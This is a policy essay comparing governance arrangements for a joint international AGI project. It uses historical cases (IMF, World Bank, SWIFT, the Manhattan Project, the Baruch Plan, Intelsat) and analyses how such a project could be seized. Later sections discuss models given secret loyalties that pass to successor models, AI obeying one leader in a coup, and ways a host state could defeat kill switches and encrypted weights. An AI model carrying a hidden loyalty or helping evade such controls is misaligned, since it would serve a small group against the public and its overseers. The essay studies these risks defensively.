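The contractor would also have influence. Malik and Stone describe several ways multinational companies can affect World Bank lending, including pressure through member governments. An AI company that trained the project's models could also apply pressure through member governments, and it would know more about the models than the governments supervising it.

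### The IMF in a crisis

Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, asks how the United States could control IMF decisions with only about 17 per cent of the votes. Part of the answer is that the managing director sets the agenda, putting each loan to the executive board after negotiating its terms with the borrower. The board can't amend those terms and almost always approves the loan unanimously, so a country that wants to change a loan has to influence the proposal before it reaches the board.

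That requires information, which the IMF restricts. Its staff do not show board members the instructions for its negotiators, because a borrower who saw them would know how much the IMF would concede. But the American board member regularly interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America, and senior Treasury officials were closely involved in negotiations with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. The IMF's location in Washington also helped.

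A joint AGI project would need strict secrecy to protect its model weights. If American officials could still talk to the staff, that secrecy would put smaller members at a further disadvantage.

Stone tested his account with data on 96 countries that took part in IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He counted how many of 19 kinds of policy condition, such as limits on public debt, applied to each country. He used American aid as a sign that a country mattered to the US government. Countries that received this aid were 39 per cent more likely to have a programme approved. Aid from other rich countries had no discernible effect.

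Countries that received more American aid also got easier terms, but mainly when they were in serious need. Among financially vulnerable countries with capable governments, those with one standard deviation more aid (a typical difference between countries) faced a third fewer kinds of loan condition. Among the least vulnerable countries with weak governments, those with that much more aid faced about 20 per cent more kinds. This pattern supports Stone's view that governments call on American help only when the stakes are high. If aid recipients simply differed from other borrowers in some unmeasured way, there would be less reason to expect the link to depend on how badly they needed a loan, though the evidence is still a correlation.

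Stone's *Controlling Institutions* extends the argument to the size of loans and the enforcement of their terms, using IMF archives, interviews and five financial crises. In his account, the formal rules work fairly well in ordinary times, but the United States takes temporary control when an urgent strategic interest is at stake. Other leading countries accept this, as long as it does not happen too often, because it keeps the United States committed to the organisation.

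The arrangement is bearable at the IMF because the damage is limited. If the United States pushes through an unwise loan, the IMF may lose money and some of its reputation, but it then returns to its normal procedures. In an AGI project, an intelligence explosion would give the leading state an unusually strong reason to take control, which it might never have to give back.

Stone also argues that states hand over extensive powers only if they expect to have broadly similar aims, since a stronger member might capture the organisation. He says this is one reason the World Trade Organization settles disputes under existing rules but has little power to make new ones. The founders in MacAskill's proposal would have to delegate far more power than the WTO's members have. They might still agree if they expected the United States to build AGI without them if they refused.

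### The World Bank without instructions

A powerful member of a shared project may get what it wants without asking. The United States has 16.05 per cent of the votes in the World Bank's main lending arm and 9.56 per cent in its fund for the poorest countries, according to the World Bank's *United States* (2026). Yet Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found that the Bank demands less of borrowers that agree with the United States.

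Clark and Dolan studied the reforms that governments had to complete before receiving general budget loans between 2005 and 2018. They measured how far each country's positions on important UN votes were from those of the United States, and compared each country with itself over time. A borrower at the greatest distance faced about 30 per cent more conditions than one at the smallest, and the conditions covered about 60 per cent more policy areas. A more typical difference, of one standard deviation, was associated with only 5 per cent more conditions. When they dropped cases with missing data, over 40 per cent of the total, only the result for policy areas remained statistically significant.

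Clark and Dolan were surprised that the people they interviewed could not recall the United States asking for easier terms. They think World Bank staff ease the terms without being asked. Some may want to please a government whose money the Bank needs, since its fund for the poorest countries asks donors for new pledges every three years. Others may share American views. Between 2006 and 2015, a quarter of the Bank's staff were American, while Indians, the next largest group, made up 6 per cent.

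This kind of influence would be hard to catch in an AGI project because there would be no order to discover. Engineers might sincerely believe that an AI that favoured American positions was giving accurate answers, and so never report the bias to the board.

Clark and Dolan also cite two studies by Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland of temporary members of the UN Security Council. Ten of the Council's fifteen seats are temporary, each with a two-year term. While countries held one of these seats, they received more World Bank projects, and their IMF loans had about 30 per cent fewer conditions. A seat does not make a country poorer or better governed, so countries probably received this treatment because powerful states wanted their votes. Clark and Dolan found that a seat had no such effect on World Bank conditions, which is one reason they doubt that direct bargaining explains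 their own results.

American influence over the World Bank also varies. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *World Bank Independence*, found that it differed between presidencies in lending to 110 countries from 1968 to 2002. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, re-examined four studies and found that the evidence of influence came from years of divided government in Washington. They suggest that presidents rely more on international bodies when they have less control over American aid. If Congress refused to fund a national AI programme, a president might use a joint project in the same way.

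### Pressure from outside

The United States has also forced decisions on SWIFT, an organisation in which its government has no vote. SWIFT is a cooperative under Belgian law that runs the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. Financial institutions from many countries own it, and American banks hold only a minority of its board seats.

In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored American sanctions. The European Union still supported the agreement and had forbidden European companies to comply with those sanctions. American officials warned SWIFT that it could face penalties if it kept serving sanctioned Iranian banks. That November SWIFT suspended several of them, against the EU's wishes. The banks that own SWIFT could hardly operate without dollars, and the US government decides who may use the American banking system.

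A joint AGI project could be just as exposed. Suppose it had its headquarters in the Netherlands and nine members with equal votes, but relied on American chips and an American contractor. Each member's Banzhaf index would be 11 per cent, but the US government could still shut down the project's work by ordering both suppliers to stop, much as it ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5.

SWIFT also shows that other states can resist the most powerful one. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain SWIFT's records, which it could do because SWIFT kept copies in the United States. When newspapers revealed this in 2006, Europeans protested, and SWIFT later stopped storing messages between European banks on American soil. The Treasury then needed European consent to obtain those messages. The European Parliament rejected the first agreement in February 2010 and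 accepted a revised one that July. Moving the data gave Europeans some control over it but did nothing to protect SWIFT from sanctions in 2018.

### When smaller members prevail

Formal rules sometimes restrain the United States. It can't block the World Bank loans that Clark and Dolan studied on its own, and the Bank has approved some that American law required the American representative to oppose. In 2003 the Security Council would not authorise the invasion of Iraq, but the United States invaded anyway because it did not need the Council's soldiers or money. A vote against an American plan for AGI would have more effect if the project could not carry out the plan without the members who objected.

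Smaller states do better when they can leave together. Stone points out that members of the European Union can sometimes credibly threaten to leave another organisation because they are committed to one another. Carnegie and Clark (2020) studied reforms at the World Bank from 1944 to 2018 and found that it usually rewarded allies of its major stakeholders, but when it was performing badly, it made concessions to other countries to prevent unrest or departures.

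An AGI project might follow the same pattern if its early models were disappointing. Smaller members could then demand the founders' rule, or a vote on new training runs, in return for staying.

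## How was control divided in earlier joint projects?

Members of a joint AGI project would stop building frontier AI themselves and rely on a promised share of control. Britain made a similar bargain during the Second World War. It had begun the first serious atomic bomb programme, but paused it and moved its experts into the much larger American Manhattan Project. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call Britain the junior partner. By early 1948, Britain had lost its formal say over the bomb and much of its access to the technology.

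### Britain and Canada in the Manhattan Project

Roosevelt and Churchill approved the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. In it, the United States and Britain promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other. They also promised not to use it against anyone else, or tell any third party about the work, without each other's consent. Britain could therefore veto the use of a weapon that only the United States had the factories to build.

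A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, oversaw the joint work. It agreed the programme, shared out scarce materials and settled disputes over the agreement's meaning. It had no written voting rule. If four of the six votes had been enough, the Americans would have needed only one partner to pass a decision, while Britain and Canada could not have passed one without them. On the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power, the United States would have had 60 per cent and Britain and Canada 20 per cent each, even though Canada had half as many seats as Britain.

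Canada had no veto over the bomb's use, however, because it was not a party to the agreement. British and American officials had already drafted the articles when Churchill wrote to Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, on 11 August to propose a Canadian seat (Churchill Archives Centre, 1943).

The agreement also protected the American lead. Scientists could exchange research with colleagues working on the same part of the project, but the committee had to approve special arrangements for sharing information about how to design, build and run large plants. Because the United States was paying far more, its president would set the terms on which Britain could profit from atomic energy after the war. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American government study from March 1946, Britain and Canada shared the American monopoly mainly through raw materials and theoretical knowledge,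 and had little share in the plants or weapons.

#### How the sharing ended

In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a note promising that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat unless both governments agreed to end it. When Roosevelt died the following April, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and the secretary of war had to ask the British for one.

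Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada made a similar promise of "full and effective cooperation" in November 1945. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how it collapsed. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans hesitated to help build them in a country so exposed to attack. They also argued that a new agreement would have to be publicly registered with the UN, which might disrupt talks on international control. The Canadian member of the committee supported them, and the committee gave up in the spring of 1946.

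Attlee, the British prime minister, then appealed directly to Truman. He argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its wartime projects and was entitled to the information it needed to restart them. Truman replied that the promise covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it meant helping Britain build plants.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act (the McMahon Act), which barred officials from sharing most nuclear information with other countries. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the political fight over the law as largely about whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme. Most members of Congress knew nothing of the wartime agreement, so they were not deliberately breaking it. Still, the Act made it much harder for any president to resume the sharing that Truman had already refused. A host state could similarly restrict sharing in a joint AGI project,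 without leaving the treaty, by passing a secrecy law that applied to the project's American staff.

Britain still had some leverage because the United States needed uranium. From July 1946 the committee split new ore equally, so British stocks grew far beyond what Britain could use while the American programme ran short. The Americans reopened talks in November 1947. Under the January 1948 deal, they regularly got most of the ore, and the three governments agreed on nine areas of information exchange. The deal also replaced the *Quebec Agreement*, ending Britain's veto over the use of the bomb. Arneson, an American official, acknowledges that his government kept sharing less than Britain wanted and attributes this to the McMahon Act.

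In 1943, British scientists' knowledge was a good reason to admit Britain, but by 1946 the Americans already had that knowledge. The United States still needed more ore, so ore gave Britain more lasting influence, though not enough to get the plant designs. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, which shows that a disappointed partner could catch up, but it took seven years.

### The Baruch Plan

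While the US government was refusing to share plant designs with Britain, it was also considering whether to give up its atomic monopoly altogether. In January 1946 the secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study international control. A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drew up the plan in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The report is also named after David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority.

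The consultants did not think a ban on atomic weapons would work if it relied on inspectors to catch cheats. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would carry out all the dangerous work itself. It would control uranium mining, own the plants that made bomb material and do all the research on atomic explosives. Countries could still run safer reactors under licence, much as members of MacAskill's project could still train models below a certain size.

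The authority would keep reviewing the line between dangerous and safe work. The consultants hoped to make some of the work safe by supplying countries with "denatured" fuel that nobody could use in a weapon. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such fuel is not technically possible, although people believed at the time that it was. The training limit in an AGI treaty could rest on a similar mistake if a model below the limit turned out to be able to automate AI research.

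The authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country could gain control of the whole system. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would know at once that it was hostile and could respond with the plants on their own. The plan kept legal ownership in one body but gave several countries a chance to acquire the capability if that body collapsed. The authority would also recruit its staff internationally, an idea NATO later tried on a warship with a crew of mixed nationality.

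It was much less clear who would direct the authority. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* leaves later negotiators to work out, "with extraordinary care and ingenuity", how the authority would be accountable to the UN and to individual countries. The balance also would not exist at first, because the United States would keep its bombs and plants during a transition of several years. The consultants reassured American readers that if the plan broke down in that time, their country would be in a favourable position.

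#### Baruch's changes and the Soviet objection

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. On 14 June 1946, Baruch presented a revised version, which Williams (2005) describes as revolutionary, to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under his revisions, permanent members of the Security Council would lose their veto on atomic matters, so the Soviet Union could not block its own punishment. Private companies would do more of the mining and refining, and the authority would own less.

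Baruch also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States revealed anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could have abandoned the process early, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, a member of Truman's cabinet, complained that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and that the plan asked it to reveal both immediately.

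Soviet officials expected the United States to dominate any authority that decided by majority vote. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, predicted that the authority would probably be American "in reality". Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, told the Security Council in March 1947 that his country could not count on the "benevolent attitude" of the majority in the control body, according to Papers Past's *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*. His plan would have kept the veto and required the United States to destroy its bombs within three months.

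The commission's vote in December 1946 was consistent with this fear. Ten of its twelve members supported the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. By the Banzhaf index, each member of a body with twelve equal votes has about 8 per cent of the voting power, so the Soviet Union and the United States would look equally powerful. But if the same ten members always vote together, the other two never decide the outcome. China would have the same reason to distrust a joint AGI project in which the other members were American allies, even if every country had one vote.

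Some American critics thought the argument about the veto was pointless. They said that if a great power broke the treaty, only war would stop it, and the other powers would be free to go to war whatever the Security Council decided. On this view, it mattered more who had bombs and plants when the treaty broke down, which is why the order of the transition was so contentious.

The Baruch Plan's failure is weak evidence about voting rules, because Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would almost certainly have failed anyway. Stalin was committed to building a bomb from August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had also lost hope and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet objection may have been sincere, but a fairer voting rule would probably not have saved the plan. The Soviet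 Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The essay *you need to know about the baruch plan*, which discusses the parallels with AI, recounts that the UN dissolved the commission in 1952 and that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was much weaker than the agency the plan had proposed.

### Intelsat

At Intelsat, the satellite organisation on which MacAskill models his plan, the allies gained formal control over time. The United States could have built a satellite network by itself. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to build one in 1962, and Comsat had ordered its first satellite before any other country signed up. But the US government wanted to win support in developing countries and to keep the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries. It also needed other governments to allow ground stations on their territory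 and to agree on radio frequencies, according to MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's history for Forethought.

European governments thought about threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc to get better terms. The Americans insisted on inviting Japan, Canada and Australia as a counterweight.

#### The 1964 agreement

Under the interim agreement of August 1964, each country's votes depended on how much it was expected to use the system, which negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. Long-distance calls within a country counted too, so calls to Hawaii increased the American share. Comsat held that share and also managed the system.

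Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 per cent. New members could receive up to 17 per cent of the votes, and each founder's share would shrink in proportion, but the American share could not fall below 50.5 per cent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because a 17 per cent reduction would take 60.1 per cent to just below half. The initial share was probably nearer 61 per cent, which is the figure used in the table.

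| Members | Votes at the start | Votes once newcomers have their full 17% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 61% | 50.6% |
| European founders | 30.5% | 25.3% |
| Canada, Japan and Australia | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| New members | 0% | 17% |

The United States always had enough votes to block a decision. To pass fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had fewer than that, so at first the United States needed at least one European government. If members could not agree on certain questions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. The three non-European allies had just enough votes to meet it, so Europe could not block such a decision permanently.

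This protection could weaken as Intelsat grew. Once the new members had their full 17 per cent, the United States could in principle have got the 12.5 per cent it needed from them, without any European support. The founders of an AGI project would face the same risk if they let in many small states that relied on American aid.

In one respect, though, Intelsat's voting rule was safer than the two-thirds rule in MacAskill's draft treaty, which the United States might be able to meet alone at first. Intelsat required a fixed amount of support beyond the American votes, so the United States could never have met the requirement alone, however large its share. The same formula would prevent the United States from meeting the draft treaty's threshold alone.

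#### Control outside the voting rules

Members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps because the Americans compromised or because the others saw no point in opposing a country with more than half the votes. Comsat also knew more about the system than the governments overseeing it, since it ran the network and awarded the contracts.

The United States was the only Intelsat member that could launch satellites. In 1965 it banned American launches of communications satellites that did not belong to Intelsat, so a European government that disliked a decision had no practical way to build its own system. France and Germany used an American rocket to launch a regional satellite in 1974, and Europe did not have its own launcher until 1979.

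Early American control also determined which technology the network would use. AT&T had been developing satellites in medium orbits, which moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the Earth. Their ground stations could be simple enough for developing countries and perhaps portable enough for soldiers. The network adopted the geostationary system, and kept it even after America's allies gained voting power. An AGI project might make equally lasting choices early on, for example about whose instructions its models follow.

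#### The 1971 renegotiation

The Europeans had accepted American dominance partly because the interim agreement required the United States to hold talks on a permanent agreement. Both sides expected the American technological lead to shrink, which would improve Europe's bargaining position. The Americans knew they would probably have to give up influence, so they tried to extend the interim period as long as possible.

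The talks began in February 1969. Japan and Australia put forward a compromise, and negotiators agreed the final text in May 1971, which took effect in February 1973. The agreement capped the American share at 40 per cent, however much the United States used the system, so the United States could no longer win a simple-majority vote alone. It also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, transferred management from Comsat to the organisation itself after a transition that ended in 1979, and set out how members could establish separate regional systems.

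Intelsat's members soon had other ways to communicate, first domestic and regional satellites and later fibre-optic cables. By the time the members privatised Intelsat in 2001, it had lost much of its importance, and a country unhappy with its decisions could use another system.

The allies waited almost nine years for a larger share of the votes and about fifteen for Comsat to stop managing the system. They could tolerate this delay because satellites changed slowly. An intelligence explosion could be over before the members of an AGI project had begun to renegotiate control.

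### Technology that needs partners

None of these projects gave its leading member a technology that might let it ignore everyone else. The American atomic monopoly came closest. During its four years, some generals and writers called for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union. But the United States had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, and a war would probably have let the Soviet army occupy Europe for at least a year. The secretary of state had already found that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviets.

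This history probably understates what a monopoly on AGI could do. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that additional nuclear weapons bring less advantage once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful. They also warn that nuclear plants and tests are easier to monitor than AI development, so the other members might not notice that one of them was about to gain such an advantage.

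The leading country also needed its partners in ways that might not apply to AGI. American satellites could not carry calls to Brazil without a ground station there. An AGI that could design chips, run factories and defend its own data centres might need nothing from abroad. At first, America's allies would have more leverage than they did in the 1960s, because they help make the chips. But Forethought acknowledges that this could change once the United States owned enough chips to develop AGI. Allies who had already delivered them might then have no more influence than Britain had in 1946.

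In its summary of the series, Forethought argues that a coalition building AGI should adopt explicitly interim arrangements. Intelsat is the best evidence that such arrangements can lead to a fairer division of power. In 1964, however, the Europeans had good reason to expect to be stronger when the talks reopened. If the leading country's advantage in AI grew every month, its partners would have less to offer in new talks than when they signed.

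## How could each arrangement be seized?

An AGI project could be seized in a day, whereas Britain lost its say over the atomic bomb over several years. The state that houses the project's computers might send in guards, or someone inside the project might turn its AI against the people it is supposed to serve.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three conditions that would help a small group seize power with AI. The AI might be loyal to an institution's leaders, it might have a secret loyalty, or a few people might have exclusive access to the strongest systems. All three could arise in a joint project, under a national winner or among competing projects, but more easily in some arrangements than in others.

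### Loyalty and access

Anyone who seizes a state needs soldiers, officials and engineers to carry out orders, and some of them may refuse. If AI did their work and obeyed one leader, that obstacle would be gone. If one country won the race, that leader would be a president or a chief executive, who could openly tell engineers to build an AI that put the leader's orders above the law. The leader might justify this by saying, plausibly, that a military system must follow the chain of command.

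A joint project has no such person on paper. Its AI would still take instructions from somebody, most likely the board, so in practice it would obey whoever controls the board. In MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, the United States settles ordinary decisions alone, so the AI would usually obey the US government without anyone breaking a rule. Obedience to the board would be much safer if nine members had equal votes.

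Competing projects would have separate leaders, none with much better AI than the others. But competition between suppliers does not help much if they share a customer. A president who wanted to replace soldiers and officials with obedient AI could ask every American company for it. Some might refuse, as Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's demands, but the president would need only one to agree.

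A secret loyalty is harder to guard against because an executive, an engineer or a foreign spy might plant it in a model without the project's leaders knowing. In a joint project, every member would use the same models, so one hidden loyalty could reach nine governments. If those models helped to build the next ones, they could pass it on. Among competing projects, a plotter would have to corrupt several companies' models to reach as far, and engineers at the other companies might expose the attempt. A government project in one country has neither rival companies nor foreign inspectors, so it is probably the easiest place to hide a loyalty.

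Forethought's comparison of one Western project with several also finds that racing increases the risk of a coup, because precautions against one take time and money. A company that fears losing its lead may not spend a month searching its AI for a hidden loyalty that probably isn't there.

Exclusive access is likely at first under every arrangement. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced systems internally before anyone else can. As AI takes over research, a company may gain more by keeping a system than by selling it, and might never release some systems. Stix and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion inside a company could let the company gain enough power, undetected, to disrupt democratic institutions.

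Stix and colleagues recommend rules on which employees may use internal systems and for what, a board to supervise that use, and confidential reports to government agencies. They also examined more than 20 enacted and proposed US and EU laws and found that in most of them the word "deploy" could cover use inside a company, so regulators may already have some of the authority they need.

Several competing companies would each have a private head start over the public, but only a small one over each other. In a joint project, much of the risk would depend on which members' officials could use the internal models. A minister in The Hague might get a monthly report while engineers and American security officers worked with the model every day. MacAskill's voting rules could prolong that inequality because they require a two-thirds majority to deploy a model. Members who blocked a release on safety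 grounds would also keep access limited to the few people already using the model.

### When the host takes the site

The risk that most distinguishes a joint project is seizure by its host state. A national government project already belongs to its host, whereas a joint project belongs to several governments but sits on one government's land, guarded by its police. Forethought considers one such case, in which the United States takes full control of the data centres after the project has created AGI.

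Such a seizure might need very little force. The president could declare an emergency, send foreign staff home, post guards at the doors and tell the contractor to take orders from a federal agency. The other founders could vote against this, but their votes would not stop the guards. Their other leverage, such as withholding chips, would be weakest at that point.

The host might also have a legal argument for seizing the project. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests that the Defense Production Act might let a president take so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far. A treaty could forbid using the Act against the project, but the other members would need an American court to enforce the treaty in time.

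A seizure would turn the joint project into a national one, built partly with the partners' money and research. The partners might end up worse off than if they had never joined, because they would have stopped their own frontier work in return for a share of control that no longer existed. How much they lost would depend on how good their own projects would have been. New Zealand would have given up very little, while Britain or Japan might have given up the chance to join a rival coalition.

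Putting the whole project in a small country would make the host less able to keep what it seized. The Dutch government could occupy a data centre in Rotterdam, but it would struggle to defend it against eight other founders or against a larger state that wanted the AI.

A host government can also seize competing companies. To get the same monopoly it would get by seizing a joint project, it would have to take over all the leading companies on its territory, which would be hard to do quietly. Any leading companies in other countries would keep operating.

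### Four proposed defences

Forethought proposes several safeguards against an American seizure. The project would divide its data centres between countries, give every founder's leaders a kill switch, and encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. Another rule would keep the AI from being loyal to one country. The draft treaty includes the divided sites and the rule on loyalty, but omits the kill switches and encrypted weights.

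#### Divided data centres

Half the computing power would be in the United States, partly to win American support and partly because electricity is cheaper there than in most of the other founding countries. If the United States seized that half, the other founders could keep working with theirs. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants hoped that dividing atomic plants among countries would preserve a similar balance.

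This works only if the foreign sites have current copies of the weights and staff who can run them. The other founders would also have to act together immediately. If the eight of them split the remaining half of the computing power equally, the United States would have eight times as much as any one of them, even before it took over private data centres at home.

The draft treaty does not clearly guarantee the division either. It puts half the computing power on American territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so the treaty, read literally, would let it host both halves.

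#### Kill switches

The leaders of all the founding countries would be able to shut down the data centres, but getting the order to them would be difficult. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends cutting the data centres off from outside networks for security, which she notes rules out a remote shutdown device. In her plan, even the American president would have to give the order through a designated person at the project. A Dutch prime minister would also need someone on site, and the host country could begin by detaining that person.

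Bostrom's suggestion that the machines stop unless they receive signed messages would help with this. If each country's inspector carried in a new code every day, detaining the inspectors would stop the machines instead of protecting them. But the host's engineers would have physical possession of the equipment and might find a way to remove the mechanism.

A leader might also wait too long to use the switch, because destroying machines worth hundreds of billions of dollars is a drastic response to a late report or a banned engineer. A careful host could take control through many such small steps. A switch that destroyed chips also wouldn't erase copies of the weights elsewhere. At Forethought's 100,000-fold pace, the host would need about three weeks to make up for losing half its chips, if the loss did not slow the research itself.

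Giving a switch to every founder also lets any one of them stop the project for bad reasons. If each founder's government has a 20 per cent chance of falling to a would-be dictator, the chance that such a person gets at least one of the nine switches is 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87 per cent. The dictator could not use the switch to take the AI, but could threaten to destroy the data centres unless the other members made concessions.

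Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* notes that the United States might not accept kill switches at all. A footnote describes a milder version, suggested by Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The footnote doesn't specify the fractions, but if they matched the founders' equity, 52 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for the other founders combined, the allies could destroy 22 per cent of the founders' chips. At the same pace, the United States would recover from that in about eight days.

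#### Split weights

Encrypted weights are useless without the key. Forethought suggests dividing control over the weights with a method such as Shamir's Secret Sharing, which encodes the key as a point on a curve. In the simplest version, the curve is a straight line and the key is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine a line, so any two people who each know a different point can work out the key. For example, if the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 4x, three people could receive the points (1, 11), (2, 15) and (3, 19), and any two of them could recover the 7.

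To require six people instead, one uses a curve with six unknown numbers:

f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each of the nine founders receives one point on the curve. Anyone with six of the points can work out the whole curve and the key, k. The full version does the arithmetic with remainders, so that five points give no information about the key.

The encryption is mathematically sound, but it protects the weights only while they are stored. To use a model in the ordinary way, the project has to decrypt its weights and load them onto chips. Whoever controls the building can then copy them, and a founder who regrets agreeing to the decryption cannot undo it. During an intelligence explosion the project would probably run its models day and night, so the weights would rarely be encrypted. The newest model would be the least protected, because training creates its weights unencrypted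 on the site.

Processors that decrypt data only inside a sealed area would make copying harder, but the host would hold the processors and have plenty of time to study them. The threshold for unlocking the weights also has the same political weakness as the founders' vote, because the Five Eyes countries would need only one more founder to reach it.

#### A rule against loyalty to one country

The draft treaty would let members restrict the model specification, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. Forethought wants these restrictions to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Building an openly partisan AI would then breach the treaty, and engineers ordered to build one would have a clear reason to report the order.

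The rule against national loyalty would not stop the AI from obeying a board that one country controls. The rule also applies to a document, so someone still has to check that the trained model behaves as the document says. After a seizure, the host could retrain the model to obey the host's orders. The treaty defines a "secure" model as one that nobody could realistically alter into an unsafe one, but it doesn't explain how to make one. The rule would be most useful before a seizure, because an AI that really had no national loyalty might refuse to help plan one.

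### An illustrative model

A simple calculation, using illustrative probabilities rather than estimates, shows how much these weaknesses matter. Suppose each founder's government has an independent 20 per cent chance of falling to someone who would misuse the AI, and that this person can take over the joint project only if at least six of the nine governments fall in the same way. The joint project's risk is then about 0.3 per cent, by the same method that gave about 2 per cent for at least five authoritarian leaders out of nine. A national project's risk is 20 per cent, because it depends on one government.

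If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the host seizes the site, the joint project avoids capture only if neither event happens. Its risk becomes 1 − 0.9 × 0.997, or about 10 per cent, almost all of it from the host. Requiring eight founders instead of six would reduce the total only from 10.3 to 10.0 per cent, while halving the chance of a seizure by the host would reduce it to about 5 per cent. A government negotiating to join therefore has more reason to worry about who guards the machines than about raising an already high voting threshold.

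A host that seized the site might remain a democracy, so not all of the 10 per cent is a risk of dictatorship. If a fifth of the hosts that seized the site had a would-be dictator in charge, the joint project's risk of dictatorship would be about 2.3 per cent. If only would-be dictators seized the site, the risk would be 10 per cent again. People in other countries may fear domination by any single state, democratic or not. For them, a joint project carries a 10 per cent chance of that outcome, compared with near certainty under a national project, which one state controls from the start.

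With three competing projects that each have a 20 per cent chance of falling, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. The chance that all three fall is 0.8 per cent. Competition therefore looks either much worse or much better than a national project, depending on what a captured project can do to the others. If q is the chance that it can dominate them, the overall risk is

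0.008 + 0.48q

This equals the joint project's 10 per cent when q is about 0.2, and the national project's 20 per cent when q is 0.4.

The formula probably overstates the risk from competition when q is high, because it allows a captured project to dominate even when it is behind. If only the leading project could dominate, and capture did not affect which project led, the risk from competition would never exceed the national project's 20 per cent.

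All these figures also depend on the assumption of independence. The table compares them with two less favourable cases. The first is the international authoritarian wave considered earlier, extended here to companies. In the second, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand always follow the United States, and one government can seize all three competing companies.

| Case | National project | Joint project, votes only | Joint project with 10% host seizure | At least one of three rivals falls | All three rivals fall |
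|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.3% | 10% | 49% | 0.8% |
| Authoritarian wave | 20% | 5% | 14% | 45% | 3% |
| Close allies and a single government | 20% | 12% | 21% | 20% | 20% |

A wave weakens the joint project but leaves it safer than a national one. In the last case the joint project loses this advantage, because a captured American government would need only one more founder. The 21 per cent figure is calculated as if a seizure of the site were unrelated to whether the American government had been captured. If only a captured government would seize the site, the figure would be about 16 per cent. Competing projects also lose their protection in the last case, since a president able to take one company could take all three.

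A joint project therefore needs founders whose politics don't shift in the same direction at the same time, which is an argument against choosing only close allies. Competing projects need companies in more than one country, with none far enough ahead to defeat the rest.

### From proposals to tests

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes further protections for an American government project. Congress would create a board of technical experts with legal power to stop a large training run or forbid an internal use of a model, and the riskiest steps would need a supermajority. She suggests appointing its members much like those of the US Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president chooses up to five people for that board, the Senate must confirm them, and no more than three may come from one party. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks, and any technical employee could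 briefly halt a training run.

These protections mainly guard against accidents and misuse. Hastings-Woodhouse puts the concentration of power outside her scope, although she asks for a plan for responding to an internal power grab. She would limit the board's own power by confining it as far as possible to technical safety and leaving strategy to others in government. The board might then have no grounds to reject an AI that passed every safety test and obeyed the president in everything.

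Some of her models have been used in other fields. In its first year, an American system for urgent intelligence warnings cut the time they took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one, and Toyota lets workers stop a production line when they see a fault. Such procedures can bring a problem to a leader's attention quickly, but they offer less protection when the leader is causing it. The nuclear safety board on which the AGI board is modeled cannot force the Department of Energy to accept its recommendations, so the AGI board would need more power than that.

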